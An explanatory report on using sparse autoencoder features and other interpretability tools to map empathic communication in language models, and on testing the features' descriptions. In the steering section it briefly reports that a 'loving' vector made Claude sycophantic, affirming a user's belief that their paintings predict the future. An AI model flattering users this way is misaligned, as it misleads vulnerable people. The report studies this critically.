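# Mapping Empathic Communication in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoder Features, and Testing the Features' Descriptions

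## Language model activations and sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a very large set. A second language model usually writes a short description of each feature, such as "empathy and support for others", and researchers have sorted features with such descriptions into categories taken from the psychology of empathy. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. It bears on whether anyone can look inside a chatbot and see what produced its warm reply to news of a death.

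In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. After some cleaning, this left one list of numbers per emotion, an "emotion vector". They then gave the model twelve messages from imagined users, including one who had lost a dog that morning after fourteen years together and one whose coworker had stolen credit for a project. On all twelve, the "loving" vector was active at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the first word of the reply. On eight other messages, chosen so that a fitting reply would differ in tone from the message, "loving" rose between the end of the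 message and the colon. Across the emotion vectors, activity at the colon predicted activity during the reply (a correlation of 0.87) better than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

So a measurable pattern precedes the warm words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that this doesn't show whether a language model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects even to the weaker phrase "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues use. It grants that the vectors change the model's output, but finds no sign of the reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in living things.

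A more important limit of the emotion vectors for this report is that the researchers chose the 171 words before they examined the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead produces features without a list of concepts, and people or other models then have to work out what each feature responds to.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes one token at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list that came in. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

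h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is what enters the layer and h″ is what leaves it. This running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added so far, and the model computes its next token from the total at the last layer.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. The colon in the example above is a token with no emotional content of its own. But about two-thirds of the way through the model, where Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements, the colon's activation contains information that attention has gathered from the whole message about the dog.

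### Why single neurons are hard to read

An activation is often hard to interpret one number at a time. Inside an MLP, each number is the output of one unit, or neuron, and some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

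The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting features share dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks whose true features they knew. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

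The pentagon's directions are not at right angles, so a signal along one of them also registers faintly along its neighbours. This interference does little harm if the signals seldom occur together. Large models' activations also have far more than two dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

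There is even less reason to interpret single numbers in the residual stream, because no operation there treats the individual axes differently from any other direction. One could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, which would change every number in the activations without changing the model's behaviour.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of a network with one neuron, which either fires or stays silent, and four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different token. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

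### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from a large collection of such sums. A sparse autoencoder does this with two matrices. The encoder E computes a strength for each feature, and the decoder D adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted a design from 2013 to language models:

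z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and b is an offset that is the same for every activation. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D and b until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, and the loss has no term for what a feature means.

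As an example with two dimensions and four features, let the activation be (1.2, 1.6) and let b be zero. Let the encoder score each feature by multiplying each number in the feature's direction by the corresponding number in the activation and adding the products.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
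| D | (−1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |

TopK keeps only feature C. The decoder computes 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which equals the activation, so the loss is zero.

Features A and B together could also have rebuilt the activation, since 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) gives the same result. Suppose that A responds to mentions of loss, B to text addressed to the reader, and C to condolences. The activation can then be read either as a condolence or as a mention of loss combined with an address to the reader, and the autoencoder uses C only because it is limited to few features. If training had not produced C, the autoencoder would have kept only B, at strength 1.6, and rebuilt the activation as (0, 1.6), losing the mention of loss. What an activation appears to contain therefore depends on which features the autoencoder has learned, and these can vary from one training run to the next.

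Reconstructing an activation exactly also doesn't show that feature C is meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having a direction for each one, without capturing any structure.

Earlier autoencoders used an L1 penalty instead of TopK. They set negative strengths to zero and added λ times the sum of the strengths to the loss, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that are used. In the example, with λ = 0.4, the loss for feature C alone is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is smallest at z = 1.8 instead of 2. The rebuilt activation is then (1.08, 1.44), a tenth too short, even though the feature points in exactly the right direction. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopts TopK to avoid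 this shrinkage. Other current designs learn a separate threshold for each feature, or set a total number of active features for a batch of tokens, so that some tokens get more than others. Barez and colleagues find that no single design is best for every purpose.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. A feature's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active, so the average density for the smallest autoencoder was below 0.03 percent. In the largest, roughly 65 percent of features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of such features to 7 percent in an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained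 on OpenAI's GPT-4.

The rebuilding is also far from perfect at this scale. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones, its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A map of the features can therefore leave out much of what the model uses.

The same equations work on any list of numbers, and some maps of empathy apply them to text embeddings. A text embedding is a single list of numbers that a separate embedding model produces for a whole sentence or message. Researchers can use features of embeddings to sort a collection of messages, but these features don't show how a chatbot composed a reply, because they aren't computed from the chatbot's activations.

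### Probes, the logit lens, steering and ablation

Two of the four other tools common in this research read activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether the user is grieving. If a probe scores well, the activations contain that information, though later layers may not use it. The logit lens multiplies a direction or an activation from the middle of the model by the matrix that normally scores possible next tokens at the last layer, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. For the "sad" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues, the list included "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The method assumes that the middle of the model uses the same format as the end, which is often only roughly true.

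Steering and ablation both intervene on a model's activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to them while the model writes. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model wrote a polite explanation of how coincidences mislead people. With the "loving" vector added at a tenth of the residual stream's usual size, it wrote that the user should not fear the "gift" and should paint with intention. A direction associated with warmth can evidently also make replies more flattering.

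Ablation removes a feature's contribution to see what the model then fails to do. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend changing only the feature's own share of the activation, x′ = x + D(z′ − z), where z and z′ hold the feature strengths before and after the edit. Replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with reconstruction error. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) combines ablation with steering. It amplifies features whose removal flips the model's judgement of an emotion, to improve that judgement where it is weak.

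Both interventions can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a model may have a second route to the same output, so ablating a feature it uses may change nothing. An edit can also change the output through a path that is inactive in normal operation, in which case the result doesn't show how the model ordinarily produces that output.

### What the word "feature" refers to

Researchers use "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits among the word's meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. With sparse autoencoders, confusion usually comes from failing to distinguish the direction, which is a column of the decoder, from the set of texts on which the feature is active and the concept that a person or a model infers from those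 texts.

Templeton and colleagues describe one feature as "transit infrastructure". It is active on texts about trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also on texts about wormholes and, at low strength, on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. "Transit infrastructure" is a fair summary of the strong cases, but something closer to "ways through" might cover the weak ones too. Both descriptions would refer to the same direction in the model's activations.

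Papers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect the concept's expression. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of the autoencoder, whatever it does, and treats its relation to human concepts as a separate question. The second definition is safer for studying empathy, because under the first, calling something an empathy feature assumes most of what researchers want to find out.

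### From an active feature to an explanation of a reply

Someone who says that a model's empathy feature produced a condolence is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The feature is active at the tokens where the reply takes shape. The encoder gives this number directly, for one autoencoder at one layer.
2. The description is right. An explainer model has usually written it from examples, and a judge model may have tested it. It has to fit the texts on which the feature is active and also predict activity on texts that nobody has yet looked at.
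3. The category is right. "Empathy and support for others" might belong with sharing a feeling, with understanding it, or with wanting to help, and the wording alone may not decide.
4. The feature shapes the reply. Only an intervention bears directly on this.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A feature might be active on every condolence because condolences are formal, and then the first claim would be true and the second false. Steering a feature might also reliably change replies even if the feature's description is wrong.

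Lamsiyah and colleagues' grades of evidence apply to the second and fourth claims. A description has weak support if it rests on a few selected examples. It has moderate support if it predicts the feature's activity on new texts, both those that fit the description and those that don't, and stronger support if it also separates the feature from similar ones. A feature's activity during a behaviour is weak evidence that the feature helps cause it. A targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence, and stronger evidence also requires controls that rule out reconstruction error and other pathways. The "loving" vector did not come from an autoencoder, but the evidence for its causal role would be moderate on this scale, because steering towards it made replies more sycophantic and steering away from it made them harsher.

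## What counts as empathic communication

Whether a feature described as "empathy and support for others" belongs in an empathy category depends on how empathy is defined, and psychologists have not settled on a definition. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an overview of recent research, the psychologist Mark Davis complains that everybody has a definition and nobody agrees. Davis and his coauthors write that researchers repeatedly mistake different processes for the same one because all are called "empathy", and mistake one process for several because it has several names.

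### Cognitive, affective and motivational empathy

The most common definition of empathy, according to *Empathy at the Gates*, has three components. Cognitive empathy, or perspective taking, is perceiving what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy, or experience sharing, is feeling the same emotion as the other person. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2026) adds that the person empathizing must still be able to tell whose emotion it is. Motivational empathy, or empathic concern, is caring about the other person's welfare and being willing to make an effort for it.

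A friend of someone whose dog died that morning might write:

- Cognitive: "The house must feel very quiet without her."
- Affective: "I cried when I read your message."
- Motivational: "I'll come over after work so you aren't alone tonight."

These components can occur separately. *The validation of a Mandarin version of the Empathy Components Questionnaire* points out that cognitive empathy does not require a similar emotional state. For example, a doctor can know why a patient is frightened and stay calm. A person can also share a feeling without understanding its cause, as when a passer-by tears up at a stranger's crying without knowing what has happened.

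Critics of empathy often use the word only for the affective component and treat compassion as something else. In that narrower sense, the offer to come over after work is kind but isn't empathy.

### Recognising, feeling, wording and coming across

All three components concern the person who empathises, but communication also involves a message and a recipient. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) separates the inner response to another person, the attempt to convey it, and the other person's awareness of the attempt. Barrett-Lennard expected "considerable slippage" between these phases, and therefore expected measures taken at different phases to be moderately related at best.

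For language models it helps to split the inner response into recognising an emotion and feeling it, which gives four things to look for.

| | Evidence in the text of a reply | Evidence in a model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emotion | The reply names or clearly responds to the right emotion | Information about the emotion is present, even if the reply never mentions it |
| Feeling the emotion | The writer professes a feeling, which may be untrue | Internal emotion representations exist, but they do not establish that the model feels anything |
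| Wording a reply that conveys care | The wording itself | Some features are active while the model writes, and interventions can test whether they shape the wording |
| Coming across as empathic | None that is sufficient, since it depends on the reader | None that is sufficient, for the same reason |

A reply can recognise an emotion and still convey little care. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a Chinese-language test in which a user hid under the blankets while their parents argued about divorce. Qwen's reply accurately mentioned the user's helplessness and heartache, but the researchers found it formulaic and lacking in warmth. They preferred a reply from Google's Gemini, which offered a tight hug in language a close friend might use.

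People can also feel empathy without putting it into words. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. A language model scored the messages for three desirable behaviours (validating emotions, encouraging the partner to say more and showing understanding) and three undesirable ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions). People's ratings of their own general empathy explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their scores. After the conversations, 87 percent thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated 9 percent that highly. Comforting a chatbot in an experiment is unusual, which may weaken the link between what people feel and what they write. The scores seem reasonable, because 150 people who compared pairs of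 conversations ranked them similarly (a correlation of 0.75).

Experts on supportive wording don't reliably predict how a message comes across either. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared raters on 200 conversations, some of which were also rated by the people who had sought support. On six of nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with the support-seekers more than experts did. The median agreement was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers' higher agreement may partly reflect a habit of generous rating that they share with support-seekers.

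The reader's beliefs about the source matter too. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe experiments in which people rated AI replies as more empathic than human ones but preferred to receive empathy from a human.

Datasets with "empathy" labels differ in which of these things they record. For *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (2018), Buechel, Buffone and colleagues asked writers to rate their own empathy because they doubted that third parties could judge it well. *SENSE-7* (2025) collected turn-by-turn ratings from the person talking to the chatbot. *Empathic Conversations* (2022) used self-reports, ratings from the conversation partner and labels from outside observers. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) explains that those observers rated how far a speaker put themselves in a suffering victim's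 place, so they had to infer an inner state from text. Probes trained on these datasets could all be called "empathy probes" but detect different things.

### Ten tactics for expressing empathy

Researchers can avoid guessing at inner states by labeling what a message does. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, built a codebook of ten such labels, which they call "tactics". They collected 101 Reddit posts in which people sought support over relationships, work, mental health and other troubles. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies, and three language models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) wrote 303.

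The researchers began with tactics from the literature, such as validation and advice. Three raters then coded replies sentence by sentence, met regularly to revise the definitions, and added tactics they kept seeing, such as self-disclosure. They dropped rare ones, including thanks, prayers and terms of endearment. The researchers assigned each tactic to a component of empathy only after they had finalized the list.

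| Component | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
| Affective | Empowerment | "You are going to get through this." |
| Affective | Validation | "You're not overreacting." |
| Cognitive | Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel." |
| Cognitive | Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed." |
| Cognitive | Reappraisal | "That was out of your control." |
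| Cognitive | Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too." |
| Motivational | Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss." |
| Motivational | Assistance | "I'm here for you if you want to talk." |
| Motivational | Questioning | "How are you feeling?" |

The tactics are better supported than the components they are assigned to, and some of the assignments are debatable. A fact about air travel can reassure a nervous flyer without much perspective taking, and "I've had that happen to me" could just as easily count as sharing an experience.

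The three raters labelled the same 100 replies to measure their agreement. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on the order of tactics. Sequences averaged 10.6 tactics, and turning one rater's sequence into another's took an average of 3.68 insertions, deletions or substitutions. A single rater then coded the remaining replies.

### The template in model replies

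The order matters because Gueorguieva and colleagues' main finding concerns sequences. They wrote each reply as a string of letters, one per tactic, and searched for a pattern that would fit many replies and cover most of each one. The result was

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

where X is emotional expression, P paraphrasing, V validation, E empowerment, A advice, I information and R reappraisal. A question mark means that the element is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the letters in the brackets, in any order.

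For example, XPVPAI is the string for the reply "I'm so sorry (X) that you lost your dog (P). It makes sense (V) that the house feels empty (P). You could make an album of photos (A), which many people find comforting (I)." This string fits the first four elements of the template. The researchers also counted replies that ended there, as long as the shorter pattern covered the whole reply. A reply that opens with "I lost mine last spring" doesn't fit, because the template doesn't include self-disclosure.

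The template fitted 83 to 90 percent of each model's replies and covered 85 to 92 percent of the tactics in those replies. It fitted 40 percent of the human replies. The researchers then tried it on replies that three later models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, wrote to 1,000 new posts, and on the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. It fitted 60 to 83 percent of each later model's replies and 6 percent of the comments.

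The models are clearly more uniform, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. In the first study, people were told to write as a close friend, at any length, while models were told to write as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words. In the second, 68 percent of the Reddit comments contained self-disclosure, which probably accounts for many of the failures to match. The second study also used a language model to label tactics, and it labelled some of them poorly. Its F1 score, where 1 means no errors, averaged 0.70 but was only 0.57 for emotional expression and 0.45 for reappraisal.

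Readers can still rate uniform replies highly for empathy. On a five-point scale, readers who didn't know the source of the replies rated the first three models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and replies written by people 3.71.

Newer models also write similar replies, by a different measure. In their coaching experiment, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the supporter, twenty times in each of five scenarios. They scored each message's novelty as 1 minus the similarity between its text embedding and the closest one from another conversation in the same scenario. Novelty averaged 0.18 to 0.20 for the models and 0.44 for randomly chosen human conversations. Some difference is expected because each model wrote twenty times per scenario, while the human messages came from many people. But the 10% of human conversations with the highest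 empathy scores were also less novel, at 0.35 to 0.38, so following the norms of good support may itself make messages more alike.

### Repetition from turn to turn

A template matters more in a long conversation, where the same tactics recur. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) trained an automatic tagger on 3,164 sentences labelled with the ten tactics. The tagger is a Llama model with ten small add-ons, each of which decides whether a sentence contains one particular tactic, using the whole reply as context. On human-written test sentences, the average F1 score was 0.80. Questioning scored 0.94 and advice 0.87, but reappraisal scored only 0.59 because recognising it depends less on wording and more on the writer's intent.

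They applied the tagger to 322 emotional-support conversations between people and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, which are all much older than today's models. Depending on the model, 64 to 89 percent of the model's turns contained advice, 63 to 80 percent contained information, and 25 to 34 percent contained questions. Human supporters asked questions in 42 percent of their turns.

Zhan and colleagues measured repetition by the "stickiness" of a tactic, which is the probability that it appears in a turn if it appeared in the supporter's previous turn. Average stickiness was 0.50 to 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for people. Stickiness can be high simply because a tactic is common. If every turn independently had an 80 percent chance of containing advice, the stickiness of advice would be 0.8. The researchers therefore also measured how often a tactic appeared when the supporter's previous turn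 had lacked it. The two rates were similar for people but far apart for models, so models do tend to repeat the tactics they have just used.

It is less certain how much of this is the models' fault. Some users may have wanted practical advice in every turn. The human supporters also wrote only 21 words per turn on average, which leaves little room for several tactics. Zhan and colleagues call the comparison conversations human–human, but Kumar and colleagues, who published them in 2025, list only the supporter as human.

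Users may mind the repetition, but the evidence is slight. In 69 conversations with user ratings, users tended to be less willing to use the system again when stickiness was higher (a correlation of −0.29). This was the only significant result among eight correlations, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

A training experiment gives firmer evidence that empathy scores and variety can come apart. Zhan and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write replies that a reward model for counselling rated highly. Its empathy score, from a separate language model, rose from 3.75 to 4.62 out of 5, but its stickiness also rose, from 0.57 to 0.67. They then added a reward for changing tactics between turns:

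D = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

Here qₖ is tactic k's share of the current turn and pₖ is its share of the supporter's previous turn, with a small adjustment to avoid zeros. D is zero when the mix of tactics stays the same and grows as the mix changes. With this reward, the empathy score reached 4.67 and stickiness fell to 0.42.

### Wording and function in four hard cases

The ten tactics are defined more by what a text does for a particular person than by its wording. "I wonder if you've considered seeing a therapist" counts as advice, for instance, although it is phrased as a remark about the speaker's thoughts. Raters agree most where wording and function coincide. In the 2025 comparison by Kumar and colleagues, experts' median agreement was 0.69 on whether a supporter encouraged elaboration, which usually means asking questions, and 0.43 on whether the supporter demonstrated understanding.

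The codebook classifies "I'm so sorry to hear that" as emotional expression, which falls under affective empathy. But a shop assistant can say the same words to soften a refusal to give a refund, without sharing the customer's feeling. When a language model produces the sentence, the label "affective" describes the kind of sentence it is, not whether there is a feeling behind it.

Two published schemes classify well-meant but unsolicited advice in opposite ways. Gueorguieva and colleagues place all advice under motivational empathy. Kumar and colleagues, who sorted 128 themes in their participants' messages into categories, put unsolicited advice under "misattuned" behaviour, though they accept that it often comes from a sincere wish to help. "Talk to your boss" is welcome after "What should I do?" but may grate after "I just need to vent", so a label based on the sentence alone can't distinguish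 the two cases. The high rate of advice in model replies could therefore count as frequent motivational empathy under the first scheme or, where the advice is unsolicited, as frequent misattunement under the second.

A fraudster might write to a widow, "You must feel so alone since he died. I'm here for you, any time." Under the codebook, the first sentence is paraphrasing, which counts as cognitive empathy, and the second is assistance, which counts as motivational empathy. The cognitive label is right, since reading someone's distress accurately requires no goodwill, but the motivational label is wrong if the next message asks for money. A definition based on purpose can fail here too. Kumar and colleagues' 2025 definition requires the goal of making the other person feel understood, which the fraudster has as a means of getting money. They also note that a transcript doesn't reveal intentions.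 Gueorguieva and colleagues see a related problem in chatbots that constantly affirm their users, since harmful flattery and helpful validation can look alike in text.

A news report might read, "The mayor embraced the widow and told her how sorry he was." This sentence describes comfort without offering any, so it would count as empathic communication if the category were defined by wording but not if it were defined by supportive function. The category could also be defined by whether a text arouses empathy in its readers, as a news report can. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) scored news texts for vivid emotion and for the number and importance of events, two qualities that earlier research had linked to empathy in readers. A text can score highly on both without offering anyone support. A feature that is active on both the mayor's story and real condolences may respond to comfort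 as a topic, so a test of the description "empathy and support for others" needs to include both kinds of text.

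## Mapping empathic messages with features of text embeddings

To find out what people write when they try to comfort someone, Kumar and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on text embeddings of the messages from their coaching experiment. They grouped the resulting catalogue of supportive sentences under the three components of empathy and a fourth category for misattuned replies.

The 968 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each held three conversations of about four minutes with GPT-4o. The model played a person who had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, had a parent with cancer or had just lost a parent. After each of the first two conversations, one group got written feedback from an AI coach, another watched a short video by a communication expert, a third got both, and a control group got neither. The 2,904 conversations contained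 16,975 messages from participants.

### From sentences to features

Kumar and colleagues split the messages into 29,520 sentence-level units and embedded each one with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They then trained two TopK autoencoders to reconstruct the embeddings, one on sentences about personal troubles and the other on sentences about work. Each autoencoder had 128 features, at most two of which could be active on a sentence.

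For example, "I'm so sorry for your loss, and he knew you loved him" might activate one feature for condolences and another for assurances that the dead person felt loved. The sentence would then count once under affective empathy and once under motivational empathy. Because each sentence has only one embedding, the result doesn't show which words activated which feature. Each sentence also gets only two features, even if it does three things.

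O'Neill, Wu and Ye (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this recent technique to more than 420,000 abstracts in computer science and astronomy, and used the features to adjust searches. According to *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), most early work aimed to interpret the embeddings themselves. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, instead used features to find what in a text predicts an outcome. In one dataset, readers saw one of two headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. About a thousand features were enough, because they only had to cover one kind of text. An autoencoder with 128 features is therefore not too small for a collection of short messages about five situations.

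*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), which Kumar and colleagues cite for their method, argues that sparse autoencoders are best at finding concepts that a researcher could not have named in advance. For concepts that the researcher can name, simpler methods often do better. The paper cites an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Kumar and colleagues made a similar division, using the autoencoders to discover what participants wrote and GPT-4o to score the six behaviours they had chosen beforehand.

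### The silhouette score

The researchers had to decide how many features to use. They tried sizes from 16 to 256 and compared them partly by the silhouette score, a measure of how well groups of points hold together, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For one sentence, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the sentence's average distance from the other members of its group and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. If a is 0.29 and b is 0.50, s is 0.42. A score near 1 means that the sentence sits well inside its group, a score near 0 means that it lies on a border, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all sentences.

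Kumar and colleagues measured distances between the original embeddings and used each sentence's two strongest features as its group labels. The score was 0.35 with 64 features, 0.42 with 128 and 0.38 with 256. They also read the descriptions and judged that 128 features gave distinct, easily interpreted themes. The advantage of 128 over 256 is small, and they don't report how much the score varies between training runs, so 128 is better understood as a convenient level of detail than as the number of ways people express empathy.

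The silhouette score also doesn't measure whether a description is correct, because it is calculated without the descriptions. If someone swapped the description for condolences with the one for job advice, the score would still be 0.42.

A high score also doesn't rule out redundant features. In a group of identical sentences, a is 0, so s is 1 however close the nearest other group is. The catalogue for personal troubles has three features described as repeating "I am so sorry", "I'm so sorry" and "I am so sorry to hear that", respectively. A person sorting the messages by hand would probably put all three kinds together.

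Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the silhouette score because it may not reflect whether a grouping is useful. In one example, they grouped 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems, first with ordinary embeddings and then with autoencoder features related to reasoning. The ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by content, such as problems about money, while the selected features grouped them by style, such as solutions that proceed with "first" and "then". Measured in the ordinary embedding space, the content groups were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random groups, and the style groups only 2 to 4. Yet a language model given only the descriptions of the style groups assigned 55 to 75 percent of their texts to the correct group.

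For empathy, style corresponds to what a sentence does for the other person, and content corresponds to what it mentions. Many of Kumar and colleagues' features seem to follow content, with descriptions such as asking about the person's dad, mentioning an updated résumé and mentioning age.

### Descriptions and the four-level tree

A language model wrote a description for each feature from the sentences that activated it most strongly. Its instructions were to act as an expert in empathic communication and describe the broad theme. Three of the researchers then arranged the descriptions into a tree with four levels. These branches come from the tree for personal troubles:

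| Category | Subcategory | Finer group | Description, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | Expressing sympathy | Apologetic language | Says sorry for a loss |
| Cognitive | Encouraging elaboration | Promoting emotional expression | Asks how the person is holding up |
| Motivational | Providing reassurance | Meaning-making | Says the dead person knew they were loved |
| Misattuned | Advice-giving | Promoting resilience | Urges the person to be strong |

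The autoencoder produced the described features, but the four categories came from psychology and the researchers' judgement. They built the tree together, which can make it more consistent but doesn't show whether separate coders would have built the same one.

Some phrases are categorized in ways that are hard to reconcile. "Get through this" and "take heart" count as motivational empathy in personal conversations but as misattuned advice in workplace conversations. This difference may be justified, since a phrase that comforts a mourner can sound dismissive to someone who has just lost a job. But each autoencoder received single sentences without the surrounding conversation, so "we'll get through this" has the same embedding and category whether it comforts a laid-off worker or irritates one.

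The researchers read the descriptions for clarity and distinctness, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test of them on sentences that the describing model had not seen. Movva and colleagues went further by having a second model look for each described concept in texts that activated the feature strongly and in texts that activated it weakly. They kept the description that best separated the two. They then tested whether the described concepts predicted the outcome in new texts, and 45 of 60 did.

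Kumar and colleagues offer evidence for the six behaviour scores. Besides the agreement with human rankings already mentioned, they found that language models came close to experts in reliability when judging empathic communication. That evidence doesn't apply to the feature descriptions, which a model wrote in a separate task and nobody compared with outside raters' judgements. Support for the individual descriptions is weak by the grades of evidence that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose.

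### What participants wrote, and how coaching changed it

Across all conversations, about 25 percent of what participants wrote was affective, 27 percent cognitive, 26 percent motivational and 22 percent misattuned. Affective empathy was more common in conversations about personal troubles (28.9 percent) than in those about work (21.0 percent), where motivational empathy was the largest category (29.4 percent).

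The motivational share should be read with caution. In personal conversations, more than a third of it comes from three features described only as short replies or, in one case, as short replies that are acknowledging or neutral. Together with features for replies such as "Yes", "Exactly" and "You're welcome", they form a group called "short, vague affirmative language". This group makes up 46 percent of the motivational category in personal conversations and about 42 percent in workplace conversations. If the researchers had left it uncategorised, the motivational share would have been roughly 15 percent instead of 26. A one-word reply can show that someone is listening, but it is weak evidence of concern for another person's welfare.

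The shares also depend on the classification scheme. Kumar and colleagues count "I'm here for you" as affective and "How are you feeling?" as cognitive, while both are motivational in Gueorguieva and colleagues' codebook. In a random sample of the human conversations, expressions of availability made up 7.3 percent of the assigned features and invitations to elaborate made up 15.3 percent. Counting both groups as motivational would raise the motivational share of that sample from 27 to 50 percent.

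Comparisons over time are safer, because the same scheme applies before and after. The researchers compared the later conversations of participants who had an AI coach with the first conversations of participants in all four groups. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Subcategory | Personal troubles | Workplace troubles |
|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | +3.9 | +2.9 |
| Demonstrating availability | +3.0 | +2.7 |
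| Encouraging elaboration | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| Giving advice | −3.8 | −5.1 |
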